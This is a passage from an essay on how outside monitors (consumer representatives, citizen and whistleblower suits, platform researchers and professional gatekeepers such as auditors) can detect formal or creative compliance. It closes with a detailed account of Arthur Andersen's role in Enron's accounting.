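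But having an interest does not disqualify a monitor. A note in *Tripartism* cites Ross Cheit's research on American safety standards, in which insurance industry representatives pushed for tough standards to reduce their losses. An insurer pays when somebody gets hurt, whether or not the paperwork was in order, so it has an interest in the standard achieving its purpose. Workers on a building site share that interest, which may be why the members of Rees's committees looked beyond the rules. The objection is stronger when a union is helping to write rules, or when the people who bear the cost are not its members.

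### Consumer representatives in insurance

Taking part in person has some value by itself. Robert Kagan studied the US agency that ran the wage and price freeze of 1971, and found that applicants were twice as likely to get an accommodating answer if they made their case in person rather than in writing. This held for small businesses, giant corporations and unions. But those who have the resources to be present all the time benefit most.

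The American states regulate insurance, and their regulators work together through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners. The association chooses consumer representatives from advocacy and other groups, and pays the expenses of those who need help. According to ThinkAdvisor's *LTCI Watch* (2015), representatives who want to stay financially independent of the regulators may serve without the money.

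In 2009 there were only a handful of these representatives, and most were volunteers. One of them, Birny Birnbaum, complained that the whole budget for consumer participation was $120,000, less than one industry lobbyist's salary (PropertyCasualty360, *Consumer Rep Complains He's Outgunned by Insurers*, 2009). He put the number of paid industry representatives at over a thousand, many of them former insurance regulators (PropertyCasualty360, *A Seat at the Table*, 2010). These are an advocate's figures, but even a much smaller imbalance would matter. Daniel Schwarcz, a law professor who was also a consumer representative, said that most of the representatives had other jobs and could do little between meetings, while the industry's lobbyists worked on the issues all the time.

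The representatives challenged conduct that broke no rule. In 2009 they wanted to discuss insurers' use of credit scores to set premiums, and one of them, Karrol Kitt, called for a proper examination of whether the scores measured risk effectively, according to Insurance Journal's *Liaisons Highlight Consumer Insurance Concerns* (2009). An inspector looking for violations would have no reason to ask that question, because the practice was permitted. Schwarcz (2011) went further in testimony to a US Senate subcommittee and criticised the regulators' whole approach. He said they had imposed strict rules on insurers' capital and on how insurers select customers, but had neglected to make the market transparent to the people buying the policies. An insurer could therefore obey all of those rules and still leave its customers unable to tell what they were buying.

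So a group with a seat but no right to sue can raise formal compliance in the discussion but cannot force an answer, and volunteers who cannot work between meetings will struggle to keep up the pressure. Schwarcz's *Preventing Capture Through Consumer Empowerment Programs* (2014) distinguishes programmes that support outside groups from "proxy advocacy", in which an independent government office speaks for consumers. Many states created such offices for utility rates in the 1970s and 1980s. Their full-time staff have the time that volunteers lack, but consumers cannot replace the officials as easily as they can leave a group that has let them down.

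### Citizen suits

Several American environmental laws let private citizens sue polluters. Under the Clean Water Act, a group must give 60 days' notice before suing, and cannot sue if the government is already "diligently prosecuting" the same violation. Many of these suits rest on reports that factories must file about their own discharges. If a factory reports discharging more mercury than its permit allows, the group can prove the breach without entering the plant. Relying on these reports is efficient, but it largely limits groups to plain breaches.

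A group can still use its standing to show that a regulator's enforcement was only a formality. In 1992 Friends of the Earth and other groups gave notice that they would sue the waste company Laidlaw over mercury discharges in South Carolina. Laidlaw's lawyer asked the state regulator to sue the company first, then drafted the regulator's complaint and paid the filing fee. The regulator and the company settled for $100,000 on the last day before the groups could sue. Although the state had formally enforced the law, the trial court found that it had not prosecuted diligently and allowed the groups' suit to proceed. The case, *Friends of the Earth v. Laidlaw*, reached the Supreme Court, which upheld the groups' standing in 2000.

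The discharges were ordinary violations, but the friendly lawsuit was lawful in form and would have defeated the purpose of letting citizens sue. The groups could challenge it because Congress had required diligence, not just the filing of a case. Without that requirement, they might have had as few grounds for a challenge as a tax inspector faced with the wine bonus.

### Whistleblower suits

The False Claims Act gives private people a much stronger incentive to sue. It imposes triple damages and penalties on anyone who knowingly makes a false claim for federal money or knowingly avoids paying money owed to the government. A private person, known as a relator, can bring the case on the government's behalf (a qui tam suit) and, if it succeeds, typically receives between 15 and 30 per cent of the recovery.

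Whistleblowers filed a record 1,297 such suits in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, according to the Justice Department's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). The previous record, set a year earlier, was 980. Settlements and judgments under the Act also reached a record of more than $6.8 billion, with over $5.3 billion coming from new and earlier whistleblower suits. Covington's *Justice Department Announces Record-Breaking False Claims Act Recoveries for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) notes that some of this money came from suits that the government had declined to join and whistleblowers pursued alone.

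The total overstates what the Treasury has received because, as TAF's *Fiscal Year 2025 Numbers at a Glance* points out, it includes large judgments under appeal, such as a $1.6 billion verdict against the drug company Janssen. Even so, the figures leave little doubt that people will enforce a law for the government if they have both the evidence and a reason to act. The Victorian safety representatives also had evidence, but they were not offered a share of the proceeds.

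The reward also affects which violations whistleblowers look for. Because they receive a share of the money recovered, they have more reason to pursue a large overcharge than a dangerous practice that costs the government little. The objection to interest groups therefore applies to individual whistleblowers too. It matters less under this Act than it would elsewhere, because the Act exists to protect federal money and whistleblowers profit by recovering it. A similar reward under a safety law might draw attention to the breaches with the highest fines.

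Most of the conduct in these cases is plain fraud, such as lying about a product's country of origin to avoid a tariff. A whistleblower can sue over that lie because it is a false statement. But the Act offers no way to challenge creative compliance. If an importer redesigns a product so that it truly falls into a lower-tariff category, the importer has made no false statement, even if the redesign has little to do with the customer's needs.

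Medically unnecessary care, which the Justice Department lists among the main areas of its health cases, is a partial exception. A clinic may have carried out the treatment, kept perfect records and used the correct billing code. But Medicare, the federal health programme for older people, pays only for care that is reasonable and necessary, so knowingly billing for unnecessary treatment can still be a false claim. Here the legislature made the purpose of the payment a condition of receiving it, so a private party with standing can sue over whether that purpose was met, provided that someone can prove in court that the treatment was unnecessary.

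The government can also end a suit that a private person brings on its behalf, a power that tripartism would deny it. Brook Jackson worked for Ventavia, a company that ran some of the sites in Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine trials, and sued over the trials' scientific integrity. The government at first declined to join the case. It later intervened to have the case dismissed, arguing that the claims lacked merit, conflicted with public-health policy and would be burdensome to litigate. In November 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal over Jackson's objection. Judge Willett wrote in *United States ex rel. Jackson v. Ventavia Research Group* (2026) that such claims "remain the Government's to control".

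The government's power to end a whistleblower's suit, subject only to a hearing, offers some protection against zealots and weak cases. But a captured government could use the same power, so a whistleblower cannot be sure of overcoming capture.

Even the present arrangement may not survive constitutional challenges. In 2024 a federal judge in Florida ruled that the whistleblower provisions were unconstitutional, in a case about claims for patients in privately run Medicare plans. An appeals court overturned that ruling on 1 September 2026 and held that whistleblowers are not "officers" whom the government must formally appoint. But it sent the case back for the judge to consider whether private suits take away powers that belong to the president, as Morgan Lewis explains in *Eleventh Circuit Rejects One Constitutional Challenge But Leaves Open Questions* (2026). Similar challenges were pending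 in two other appeals courts that month, according to Dinsmore's *In Zafirov, 11th Circuit Upholds FCA Qui Tam Provisions Under Appointments Clause*.

### Researchers with access to platform data

The European Union's Digital Services Act gives outsiders access to information, but not a seat at the negotiating table or a right to prosecute. Its strictest duties apply to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These services must assess and reduce "systemic risks", including risks to elections, public health and children. A platform could easily comply only on paper, by publishing a long risk assessment and leaving its product unchanged.

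Article 40 of the Act lets researchers check on a platform by requesting its public data, such as posts and the number of people who saw them. Since late October 2025, researchers vetted by a national regulator can also request internal data. They must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and publish their results free of charge. The platform can ask the regulator to change a request that would endanger security or trade secrets, but the regulator decides.

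This power suits the problem of formal compliance better than a right to sue over breaches, because the researchers do not need a violation to begin. They can study whether a safety feature reduces harm even if the platform has described it accurately and introduced it on time. They also do not need to reach a consensus with the company, so Seidenfeld's doubts about collaboration apply less here. They do need usable data, and that has been the main dispute.

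In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made it burdensome for researchers to request public data, and often left them with partial or unreliable data. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million, partly because X's terms barred eligible researchers from collecting public data independently and its application process put unnecessary obstacles in their way. A platform can thus comply with the duty to admit monitors in form only, as it might with any other duty, by offering an application form and a data tool that give researchers little they can use. Researchers could report the obstacles but depended on the Commission to impose a fine.

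## Gatekeepers: professionals who can refuse consent

An auditor who finds false figures in a company's accounts can refuse to sign them, whereas a researcher who finds that a platform's safety feature does nothing still needs a regulator to act on the finding. Gatekeepers often use the threat of refusal to bargain. As Cunningham (2007) explains in *Beyond Liability*, a gatekeeper tries to get the company to correct a false statement before publishing it, and resigns or withholds support if the company won't.

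Gatekeepers usually keep what they learn confidential, so a company that loses one auditor may find another who does not know why the first one left. Some gatekeepers must also act as whistleblowers. Cunningham notes that a 1995 US law requires auditors who discover illegal acts to report them within the company, and then to the Securities and Exchange Commission if the company does not respond satisfactorily.

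Gatekeepers also differ in how well they know their clients. *A History of Online Gatekeeping* (Zittrain, 2006) describes Kraakman's distinction between bouncers, who turn people away on simple grounds, and chaperones, who have long relationships with their clients and can judge and influence more complicated conduct. Catching creative compliance requires a chaperone, because a well-designed scheme passes every simple test. But a chaperone's long relationship with a client creates the same risk of capture as an inspector's yearly visits to the same factory.

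### When the law should hold a gatekeeper liable

Kraakman's 1986 article set four conditions for penalising a gatekeeper who fails to refuse:

- **Penalties on the wrongdoer are not enough to deter serious misconduct.** Managers of a company close to bankruptcy may lie about its finances to keep their jobs, and a fine on the company will hardly worry them.
- **The gatekeeper has too little reason of its own to refuse.** An employer who profits from cheap labour will not readily turn away people who have no right to work. Kraakman mentions proposals to penalise such employers.
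- **The gatekeeper can and will stop the misconduct reliably, whatever the wrongdoer wants and whoever else is selling the same service.** Early file-sharing services failed this test once newer programs let users swap music without any central company that a court could shut down.
- **Legal rules can get the gatekeeper to detect the misconduct at a reasonable cost.** A newspaper already edits what it prints, so checking for libel adds little. The operator of an online message board in the 1990s would have had to judge the truth of whatever its users posted.

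The third condition is often the hardest to meet. Kraakman (1998) wrote in a later survey, *Vicarious and Corporate Civil Liability*, that gatekeeping against deliberate misconduct depends largely on how easily wrongdoers can "contract around honest gatekeepers". If nine auditors refuse a client and the tenth accepts, the client still gets its signature, so each extra auditor makes a signature easier to get. Under tripartism, by contrast, each extra public-interest group makes capture harder.

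### The reputation argument

A company that investors do not yet trust can hire someone they do trust to vouch for it. The legal scholar John Coffee, whom Laidlaw (2010) quotes in *A framework for identifying Internet information gatekeepers*, defines a gatekeeper as a "reputational intermediary". Huang, in a University of Chicago dissertation, explains how this can keep an auditor honest. If an auditor misses a fraud, investors become wary of its other clients and charge them more for capital, so companies have less reason to hire it. An auditor with a good name saves its clients money and can charge higher fees, which gives it a reason not to risk that name for one client.

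The argument can be put as an inequality. An auditor who cares only about money will refuse to sign false accounts if

*p* × (*R* + *D*) > *F*

where *F* is the profit it would lose by refusing the client, *p* is the chance that the fraud comes to light and people blame the auditor, *R* is the profit it would then lose from its damaged reputation, and *D* is the damages it would have to pay.

Suppose *F* is $1 million, *R* is $45 million, *D* is $5 million and *p* is 10 per cent. Signing costs the auditor $5 million on average and earns it $1 million, so it refuses. With these values of *F*, *R* and *D*, it should refuse whenever *p* is above 2 per cent. The auditor would refuse even if it never had to pay damages, because the expected loss from damage to its reputation is $4.5 million. In *Market Lessons For Gatekeepers*, Stephen Choi argued that in many situations contracts alone should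 give certifiers enough reason to screen accurately, though he accepted that markets may fail.

The argument can fail because the partner in charge of a client may have different incentives from the audit firm as a whole. Suppose this partner would lose $500,000 of income if the client left. If the firm's 100 partners share the $50 million loss equally, the partner's share is also $500,000, and a 10 per cent chance of losing it is an expected loss of only $50,000. The partner therefore signs, although the firm would do much better to refuse. Refusing would be better for the partner only if exposure cost him or her more than $4.5 million on top of that share, perhaps through dismissal. A firm can reduce this danger by letting partners who do not depend on the client make the final decision. But if the client also buys enough consulting to raise *F* above $5 million, the whole firm has a reason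 to sign.

The argument also fails when exposure is unlikely. If *p* is 1 per cent, signing costs $500,000 on average and the auditor accepts the client. The odds of exposure depend partly on the regulator. Huang points out that a regulator can catch fewer wrongdoers but punish each more severely, and still deter misconduct as much as before. Gatekeepers then have less to fear, because fewer of their own failures are discovered. They are therefore a poor substitute for inspectors, since part of their incentive to be careful comes from the chance that an inspector will find what they missed.

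Finally, reputation matters less when clients have few alternatives. If only a handful of firms can audit a large company, a disgraced auditor may keep most of its clients. In the example, if *R* falls to $4 million, signing costs only $900,000 on average, and the auditor signs. Having more auditors to choose from makes it easier for honest clients to leave a bad auditor, but also for dishonest clients to replace one who refuses to sign.

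### Designs for liability and rewards

If reputation is not enough, the law can increase *D* or pay the gatekeeper for refusing. The table shows what each design should do in theory.

| Design | Gatekeeper's care | Price | Risky clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence: pays if it was careless | Enough to satisfy a court | Rises by the cost of that care | Accepts them if its records show enough checks |
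| Full strict liability: pays for the client's fraud even if it was careful | Every precaution that saves more than it costs | Rises by the expected damages as well | Refuses them or charges them more |
| Limited strict liability: pays regardless of care, up to a cap or a fixed share | Less than under full strict liability | Rises by less | Accepts more of them, especially if the limit is low |
| Rewards: receives money for catching wrongdoing | Searches harder for fraud | May fall, if the client does not fund the reward | More willing, because there is more to find |

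A negligence rule seems the fairest, but it encourages ritualism. A court sees the gatekeeper's records, so the gatekeeper has a reason to produce good records whether or not they help to find fraud. According to *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (Tuch, 2017), one well-known flaw of such liability is that gatekeepers may try harder to escape it than to prevent wrongdoing. Frank Partnoy, whose proposal appears in *Barbarians at the Gatekeepers?* (2001), likewise thought gatekeepers spent too much on meeting the requirements of a legal defence.

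Strict liability removes the reason to build up a file, because a file is no defense. But it can harm the market the gatekeeper serves, a problem *Gatekeeper Liability* (Hamdani, 2003) examines. Suppose an auditor has 100 clients and cannot tell which five are frauds. An audit costs $500,000, and each fraud will cost the auditor $20 million. To break even, it must charge every client $1.5 million. If 50 honest companies decide that a stock-market listing is no longer worth the price, the cost of the five frauds is spread over the remaining 50 clients, and the fee rises to $2.5 million. More honest companies then leave, while the frauds stay because they gain most from the auditor's signature. The problem shrinks as the auditor gets better at telling honest clients from frauds.

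A gatekeeper may also protect itself by refusing whole groups of customers. Banks are responsible for keeping out money launderers, and Huang describes how each bank has a reason to be a little stricter than its rivals, so that the launderers go elsewhere. The rivals do the same, and they all end up spending more on screening than is good for society. Some banks have left Caribbean countries. Some of the harm falls on honest people who lose access to a bank account, and Kraakman had already listed harm to innocent third parties among the drawbacks of gatekeeping.

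Coffee and Partnoy both wanted strict liability with a limit. Coffee's 2004 proposal would cap what a gatekeeper pays at a multiple of the annual revenue it had received from the client. If the multiple is ten, and we ignore reputation and the auditor's costs, an auditor who would lose one year's fees by refusing should refuse whenever *p* is above 10 per cent. The size of the client doesn't change this threshold, because the penalty grows with the fee. But an auditor who expects to keep the client for five years has five times as much to lose, and should refuse only if *p* is above 50 per cent. The multiple would therefore have to be large to make refusal worthwhile for an auditor who expects to keep a client for many years.

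Partnoy would make the gatekeeper pay a percentage of the damages its client pays for securities fraud, and disclose that percentage in advance. A gatekeeper who had agreed to 10 per cent would owe $20 million on a $200 million settlement. Investors can treat a low percentage as a warning. Because the penalty is tied to the harm, this works better than Coffee's cap when a small client does great damage, but the cap gives the gatekeeper more protection from ruin. Choosing between the two proposals would require knowing how much deterrence is enough, and Giudici concludes that nobody can work out the best level when several kinds of liability overlap, as they do for auditors.

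Cunningham objects that all these designs rely on threats. Auditors have long resisted any duty to look for fraud, partly because showing that they can find it would expose them to liability when they miss it. A reward could change this. In the example where *p* is 1 per cent, a payment of a little over $500,000 for refusing would make refusal the better choice.

It is hard to decide when to reward gatekeepers for refusing consent. If every refusal earned a reward, they would refuse honest clients too. But if they had to prove that a fraud would have taken place, the best gatekeepers would have the least evidence, because they would have stopped the fraud before it happened. Hamdani and Kraakman suggested that after an event such as false reporting, a company's outside directors could claim a reward by proving that they had done their job properly. This would reward careful directors, but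 only at companies where something had gone wrong.

Another proposal, by Stavros Gadinis and Colby Mangels, would have gatekeepers report any suspicion of wrongdoing to a regulator, as banks do with suspected money laundering, and receive immunity in return. Gatekeepers who have to act on mere suspicion would find it harder to ignore wrongdoing. Tuch supports the idea but shows how hard it would be to set the scope of the immunity. If it is narrow, a bank that reports its suspicions about a share offering must still investigate to avoid liability, possibly more thoroughly because it has admitted to seeing warning signs. Broad immunity would let the bank stop investigating once it has reported.

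### Lawful shams

None of these designs works well against creative compliance, because they penalise gatekeepers only for a client's unlawful conduct or reward them for catching it. An orphan subsidiary that really fit the definition in the Companies Act broke no rule, so an auditor who approved it would have had no damages to fear on that account (*D* is zero in the inequality). Strict liability does not help, because it makes the gatekeeper pay for the client's breaches and there are none. A duty to report suspected wrongdoing does not help either.

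*F* may be larger than usual, because the gatekeeper can sell advice on building the scheme as well as approval of it. Cunningham puts lawyers and auditors at opposite ends of the range of gatekeepers. Auditors mainly review what others have prepared, whereas lawyers take a leading part in designing transactions and also write opinions on the legality of those transactions. A lawyer who does both for the same scheme is reviewing their own work.

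Reputation might still restrain a gatekeeper if investors blamed it for a lawful scheme that misled them. But managers choose their advisers, and some want advisers who are good at finding ways around the rules. Exposure could attract such clients to a tax lawyer, which would make *R* negative. Heavier liability could even increase the demand for lawful shams. An auditor who fears paying damages will not sign doubtful accounts, and the client can remove the doubt by rearranging its affairs to fit the exact wording of the rules.

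### Compliance advisers

Companies now also hire law and accounting firms to design their compliance programmes and to investigate when these fail. Asaf Eckstein and Roy Shapira, in *Compliance Gatekeepers* (2024), find that these advisers hardly ever face a lawsuit, even after enormous failures. To get past the first stage of a case, plaintiffs generally have to show that the adviser acted in bad faith, which requires internal documents. Shareholders may want to sue but cannot get these documents, and the company's managers, who have them, do not want to sue an adviser who could reveal embarrassing facts about management. The doctrine of *in pari delicto* ("in equal fault") also blocks many claims that the company itself might bring for negligence or breach of contract, because it stops one wrongdoer from recovering money from another.

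Reputation is not a sufficient check on these advisers, because they want prosecutors and investors to think them strict but the managers who hire them to think them accommodating. They can keep up both reputations because outsiders rarely learn what went wrong or whose fault it was. When a programme fails, the managers can say they followed expert advice, and the advisers can respond that their advice depended on what the managers told them.

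The authorities strengthen this arrangement by rewarding companies for using outside experts. The US Justice Department often requires a company to hire an independent monitor in return for lenient treatment, and courts give credit to boards that took professional advice. A company can therefore gain from hiring an adviser even if the advice doesn't improve its conduct, which makes the hiring itself a form of formal compliance.

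Eckstein and Shapira would give this credit only if the adviser faces a real threat of liability, or at least has to work transparently. They would also make exceptions to *in pari delicto* and let shareholders inspect documents about the advisers' work, with a cap on damages so that advisers do not become too cautious. These changes would help most when managers' interests conflict with shareholders', and less when both gain from breaking the rules, which Eckstein and Shapira acknowledge can happen. If pollution is profitable even after the fines, shareholders have little reason to sue the adviser who overlooked it, and neighbours who own no shares cannot bring a shareholder suit.

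### Firms that police other firms

Most gatekeepers depend for their income on the people they check. *The New Gatekeepers* describes the reverse arrangement, in which regulators require large companies to police the businesses they deal with. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, BP had to audit the environmental compliance of the companies operating its offshore platforms. American Express has to monitor independent debt collectors and call centres for deceptive practices, and regulators expect Pfizer to make sure its suppliers and outside laboratories follow health and safety rules. The large company's contracts must give it the right to inspect the other business, and it must pressure or punish that business for violations.

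Here the gatekeeper is usually the customer. A call centre may go out of business if it loses American Express as a client, but American Express can hire another call centre, so *F* is small for the enforcer and the threat of refusal is severe. Regulators also find it easier to supervise one large company they already oversee than hundreds of its contractors.

This approach works against a common form of creative compliance, in which a company hands risky work to a contractor or subsidiary so that any violation is legally someone else's. Van Loo (2020), in *The Revival of Respondeat Superior and Evolution of Gatekeeper Liability*, argues that handing off the work is less effective than people believe, because in areas such as consumer protection, employment and the environment the law now holds large companies liable for failing to police third parties.

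But the enforcing company may have reasons to be lenient. Laidlaw observes that gatekeepers usually do not benefit from the misconduct they could prevent, but a bank benefits when its debt collector deceives people into paying, as long as nobody finds out. Facebook had a duty to restrain the developers of apps on its network, yet the consultancy Cambridge Analytica gained access to millions of users' accounts, and popular apps presumably helped keep people on the site. Van Loo considers these arrangements too new for firm conclusions and warns that, if badly designed, they could give private companies a great deal of unaccountable power. A regulator also has to check that the company actually polices its partners, because a company can put a right of inspection in every contract and never use it.

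## Enron and Arthur Andersen

Enron, an energy company based in Houston, was the seventh largest publicly traded company in the United States when it filed for bankruptcy on 2 December 2001. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen had approved its accounts every year. Andersen knew Enron well, had helped to design many of its transactions and could refuse to approve the accounts. Few gatekeepers have been better placed to judge the substance of a deal rather than its form.

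Most of the evidence comes from three investigations. *Report of Investigation* (Powers, Troubh and Winokur, 2002) examined Enron's dealings with partnerships that its own employees ran. *The Role of the Board of Directors in Enron's Collapse* (Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, 2002) drew on subpoenaed documents and interviews with 13 directors. *Final Report of Neal Batson, Court-Appointed Examiner* (2003) assessed for the bankruptcy court whether Andersen and others might be liable.

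### The 3% rule

A special purpose entity is a company or partnership that a firm sets up for a narrow task, such as holding one asset and the debt that paid for it. American accounting rules in the 1990s required the firm to include the entity's profits and debts in its own accounts unless an independent owner controlled the entity, put up at least 3% of its capital and kept that money at risk throughout.

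The rule was presumably meant to separate real outside businesses from parts of the firm itself. Staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) treated 3% as the minimum and said that the right amount depended on the circumstances. But a firm could easily aim for the 3% figure, arrange or guarantee the other 97%, and still keep the debt off its books. Enron had strong reasons to try this, because it was already heavily in debt and its energy-trading business depended on a good credit rating.

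### Chewco

In 1993 Enron and the pension fund for California's public employees each put $250 million into a partnership called JEDI. They controlled it jointly, so Enron left JEDI's debt off its balance sheet. In 1997 Enron wanted the pension fund to join a bigger partnership, and agreed to buy out the fund's share of JEDI for $383 million. Enron then needed a new partner to keep JEDI's debt off its balance sheet.

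Enron's chief financial officer, Andrew Fastow, proposed to run the new partner, Chewco, himself. Lawyers told him that Enron would have to disclose his role to shareholders. Michael Kopper, who worked for Fastow but was too junior for the disclosure rule to apply, ran it instead.

Nobody outside Enron wanted to invest. At first Chewco borrowed the whole $383 million from two banks, with Enron's guarantee. By the end of the year it had replaced those loans with three sources of money:

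- a $240 million loan from Barclays Bank, which Enron guaranteed
- a $132 million advance from JEDI, the partnership it was buying into
- $11.5 million of equity, almost exactly 3% of the total

Kopper supplied about $125,000 of the equity. Barclays supplied the remaining $11.4 million through two shell companies, under documents that used the terms "certificates" and "yield" instead of the notes and interest of a loan agreement. This let Barclays treat the money as a loan while Enron treated it as equity. Powers and colleagues say this was not unusual at the time.

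But Barclays insisted that the shell companies deposit $6.6 million in cash as collateral, which JEDI provided. The deposit protected that much of Barclays' money, so at most $4.9 million of the equity was at risk, or about 1.3% of Chewco's capital. Chewco therefore failed the test, which meant that JEDI failed it too.

When Enron and Andersen reexamined the deal in autumn 2001, they agreed that Enron's accounts should have included both entities since 1997. The table shows the effect in millions of dollars.

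| Year | Net income first reported | Reduction | Debt added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 105 | 28 | 711 |
| 1998 | 703 | 133 | 561 |
| 1999 | 893 | 153 | 685 |
| 2000 | 979 | 91 | 628 |

JEDI had also helped Enron to profit from its own share price. JEDI owned 12 million Enron shares, and Enron recorded part of their rise in value as income, which accounting rules generally forbid. When the shares fell in early 2001, Enron left its $90 million share of the loss out of its accounts. Kopper and the friend to whom he had transferred part of his interest received more than $10 million on their $125,000 investment.

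### A hedge with nobody on the other side

Enron owned large stakes in other companies and had to report any fall in their value as a loss. A firm can hedge against such a loss by paying an outsider to take on the risk, but Enron's stakes were too big and too hard to sell for any outsider to do this on acceptable terms. So in 2000 Enron created four special purpose entities, the Raptors, to act as the outsider.

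The first Raptor was a company called Talon. LJM2, a partnership that Fastow ran, invested $30 million in it to satisfy the 3% rule. Enron contributed its own shares, and contracts to receive more of them, with a market value of $537 million. Talon had to hold the shares for three years, so Enron valued them at about 35% less and counted the $187 million difference as money that Talon could use to cover losses.

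Under an unwritten understanding, Talon would not hedge anything until LJM2 had received at least $41 million. Enron therefore paid Talon $41 million for an option that would pay off only if Enron's own share price fell. They ended the option early, with Talon returning $4 million to Enron, and LJM2 received its $41 million. LJM2 had now taken out $11 million more than the $30 million it had put in, so any cash left in Talon had in effect come from Enron. LJM2 later invested another $6 million, which was less than its gain. For accounting purposes, its original $30 million was still treated as "at risk".

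Talon then hedged Enron's stake in Avici Systems, a technology company, by agreeing to pay Enron for any fall in Avici's shares and to receive any gain. The contract was dated 3 August 2000, when the shares hit their all-time high of $162.50, but the parties agreed on it only in about mid-September, when the price was $95.50. No real insurer would cover a loss that had already happened, but LJM2 had received its money and had little reason to object.

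The contract let Enron offset a loss of nearly $75 million in that quarter's accounts. Talon now owed Enron the money but could pay only with what Enron had given it, mostly Enron shares. Enron's shareholders still bore the loss on Avici, because the asset backing the hedge already belonged to them. Enron's head of research, Wincenty Kaminski, told Batson's investigators that the arrangement was like buying insurance for your house from your wife. Notes from a May 2000 meeting of the board's finance committee read, "Does not transfer economic risk but transfers P&L volatility."

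The arrangement could last only while Enron's share price held up. In late 2000 and early 2001, Enron's shares and its investments both lost value, so the Raptors owed more and had less to pay with. Enron added more of its own shares, then closed the Raptors in September 2001 and announced a $544 million loss after tax. Over the five quarters up to then, it had reported pre-tax earnings of $1.5 billion, excluding the charge for closing the Raptors. According to Powers and colleagues, the figure would have been $429 million without the Raptors.

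### Lawful devices, broken rules and hidden facts

People often speak of Enron's accounting as a single fraud, but an auditor's responsibility differs from one device to another.

Some devices seem to have met the rules. The original JEDI had a genuine outside partner with $250 million at stake. Replacing Fastow with Kopper avoided disclosure because the rule did not cover Kopper, although he still lacked the approval that Enron's own code of conduct required. Enron also preferred to promise lenders repayment through a type of swap, because an outright guarantee would have meant, in one employee's words, "additional unwanted footnote disclosure". These are cases of creative compliance, similar to the orphan subsidiary.

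Other Enron entities broke the rules, including Chewco and one that Enron used in 1999 to hedge its shares in the internet company Rhythms NetConnections. Andersen later admitted that it had been wrong to approve the Rhythms entity. Enron also gave the Raptors its own shares in exchange for $1 billion of promissory notes, and recorded the notes as an increase in shareholders' equity. Andersen accepted this basic error until August 2001. Powers and colleagues thought the Raptors themselves appeared to violate several rules, or at least raised serious doubts about whether they complied.

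In a few cases Enron hid the decisive fact from Andersen. Andersen's chief executive testified to Congress that the firm had not known about Chewco's cash collateral. Andersen accountants told Batson that Enron's officers had also secretly agreed to repay equity that was supposed to be at risk in other entities. The accountants said they would have rejected the accounting had they known.

The reports conflict over whether Andersen could fully understand the Raptors. Powers and colleagues had no doubt that its accountants could understand all the Raptors' critical features. Batson, who could take sworn statements from Andersen staff, found that an Enron accountant had apparently concealed from Andersen that no hedging could begin until LJM2 had received its $41 million. This condition was important because it showed that the outside investor would have almost nothing at stake. But Andersen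 did not need to know about it to see that Talon would pay Enron with Enron's own shares.

Andersen also could not claim that the law required only literal compliance. In *United States v. Simon*, a 1969 case about auditors, a federal appeals court held that following accounting principles was evidence of good faith but not conclusive. The "critical test" was whether the accounts as a whole fairly presented the company's position. An American auditor could therefore object to a lawful sham, much as Britain's Financial Reporting Review Panel could invoke the "true and fair view". Batson applied a similar standard and judged Enron's accounts misleading whether or not the accounting was technically correct.

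### What Andersen told the audit committee

In February 1999 four Andersen representatives met in London with Enron's audit committee, the directors who oversaw the company's accounts and its auditor. They handed out a one-page sheet that rated several accounting issues as high risk. David Duncan, who led Andersen's work for Enron, had written on his own copy that Andersen was "on board with all of these, but many push limits". A colleague at the meeting later confirmed through his lawyer that they had discussed this with the directors. Andersen gave similar briefings once or twice a year until 2001.

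The committee's chairman, Robert Jaedicke, a former professor of accounting, did not remember hearing that the practices pushed limits. He testified that when directors asked Andersen what it thought of the transactions, "the usual expression was one of comfort". Andersen and the directors both had a reason to remember the meetings in their own favour. But the sheet survives, and the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found that no director objected or asked for a second opinion.

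Andersen was blunter in private. Its internal reviews for 1999 and 2000 put Enron in the "Maximum" risk category, partly because of "Form over substance transactions". On 5 February 2001, 14 senior partners met to decide whether to keep Enron as a client. They discussed Fastow's conflict of interest and the size of the profits from his partnerships, and decided to keep it. In a slide for the audit committee, Andersen wrote that Enron's deals often required "extreme" judgement. When the committee saw the slide a week later, the word was "significant", although Duncan's notes suggest that he may have said "extreme" aloud. He also told the directors that Andersen would give the accounts a clean opinion.

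The more serious omission was how much of Enron's income came from its most aggressive accounting methods. Batson found that Andersen had calculated this for its own use but did not give the committee the figures. In 2000, six accounting techniques produced virtually all of Enron's $979 million net income, but a director who hears that a practice is risky may reasonably assume that it is a small part of the business.

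Enron's "prepay" transactions show how Andersen used its bargaining power. These were bank loans routed through a circle of commodity trades so that Enron could report the borrowed money as cash from its operations. They supplied all of its $1.2 billion operating cash flow in 1999. The accounting was valid only if the company in the middle of the circle was a real business, so Andersen asked for letters from two such companies, both shells set up by banks. It accepted the letters even though the facts in them did not show that the companies were real businesses. Requesting and filing a letter regardless of its contents is regulatory ritualism, in this case by the gatekeeper.

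Andersen suggested that Enron disclose the prepays in its accounts for 1999 and 2000, but Enron's managers refused. Andersen then decided that the accounts would not be misleading without the disclosure, and it neither used its veto nor took the dispute to the audit committee.

### Fees and objectors

Andersen's fees from Enron rose from $26.5 million in 1998 to $46.4 million in 1999 and $47.9 million in 2000. Batson reports that most of the fees were for examining Enron's accounts and internal controls and for consulting on how to account for special purpose entities. By 1999 Enron was Andersen's largest client. At least 86 Andersen accountants had gone to work for Enron since 1989, some in senior finance posts.

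Enron's records show that Andersen's fees for advice on Chewco and Fastow's partnerships came to $5.7 million between 1997 and 2001, including about $1.3 million for the Raptors. That is less than a twentieth of what Enron paid Andersen from 1998 to 2000 alone, so the advisory fees were probably not why Andersen approved the structures. Keeping Enron as a client was worth more. But through its advice, Andersen had helped to build the structures it was auditing, so it could not reject them without repudiating its own work.

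Some people at Andersen did recognise the problems behind Enron's formal compliance. In May 1999 Benjamin Neuhausen, a senior accountant, warned Duncan that Fastow's first partnership would bring "conflicts of interest galore", and asked why any director "in his or her right mind" would agree to it. Batson found no evidence that Andersen passed the full strength of such concerns on to the directors, who approved the partnership that June.

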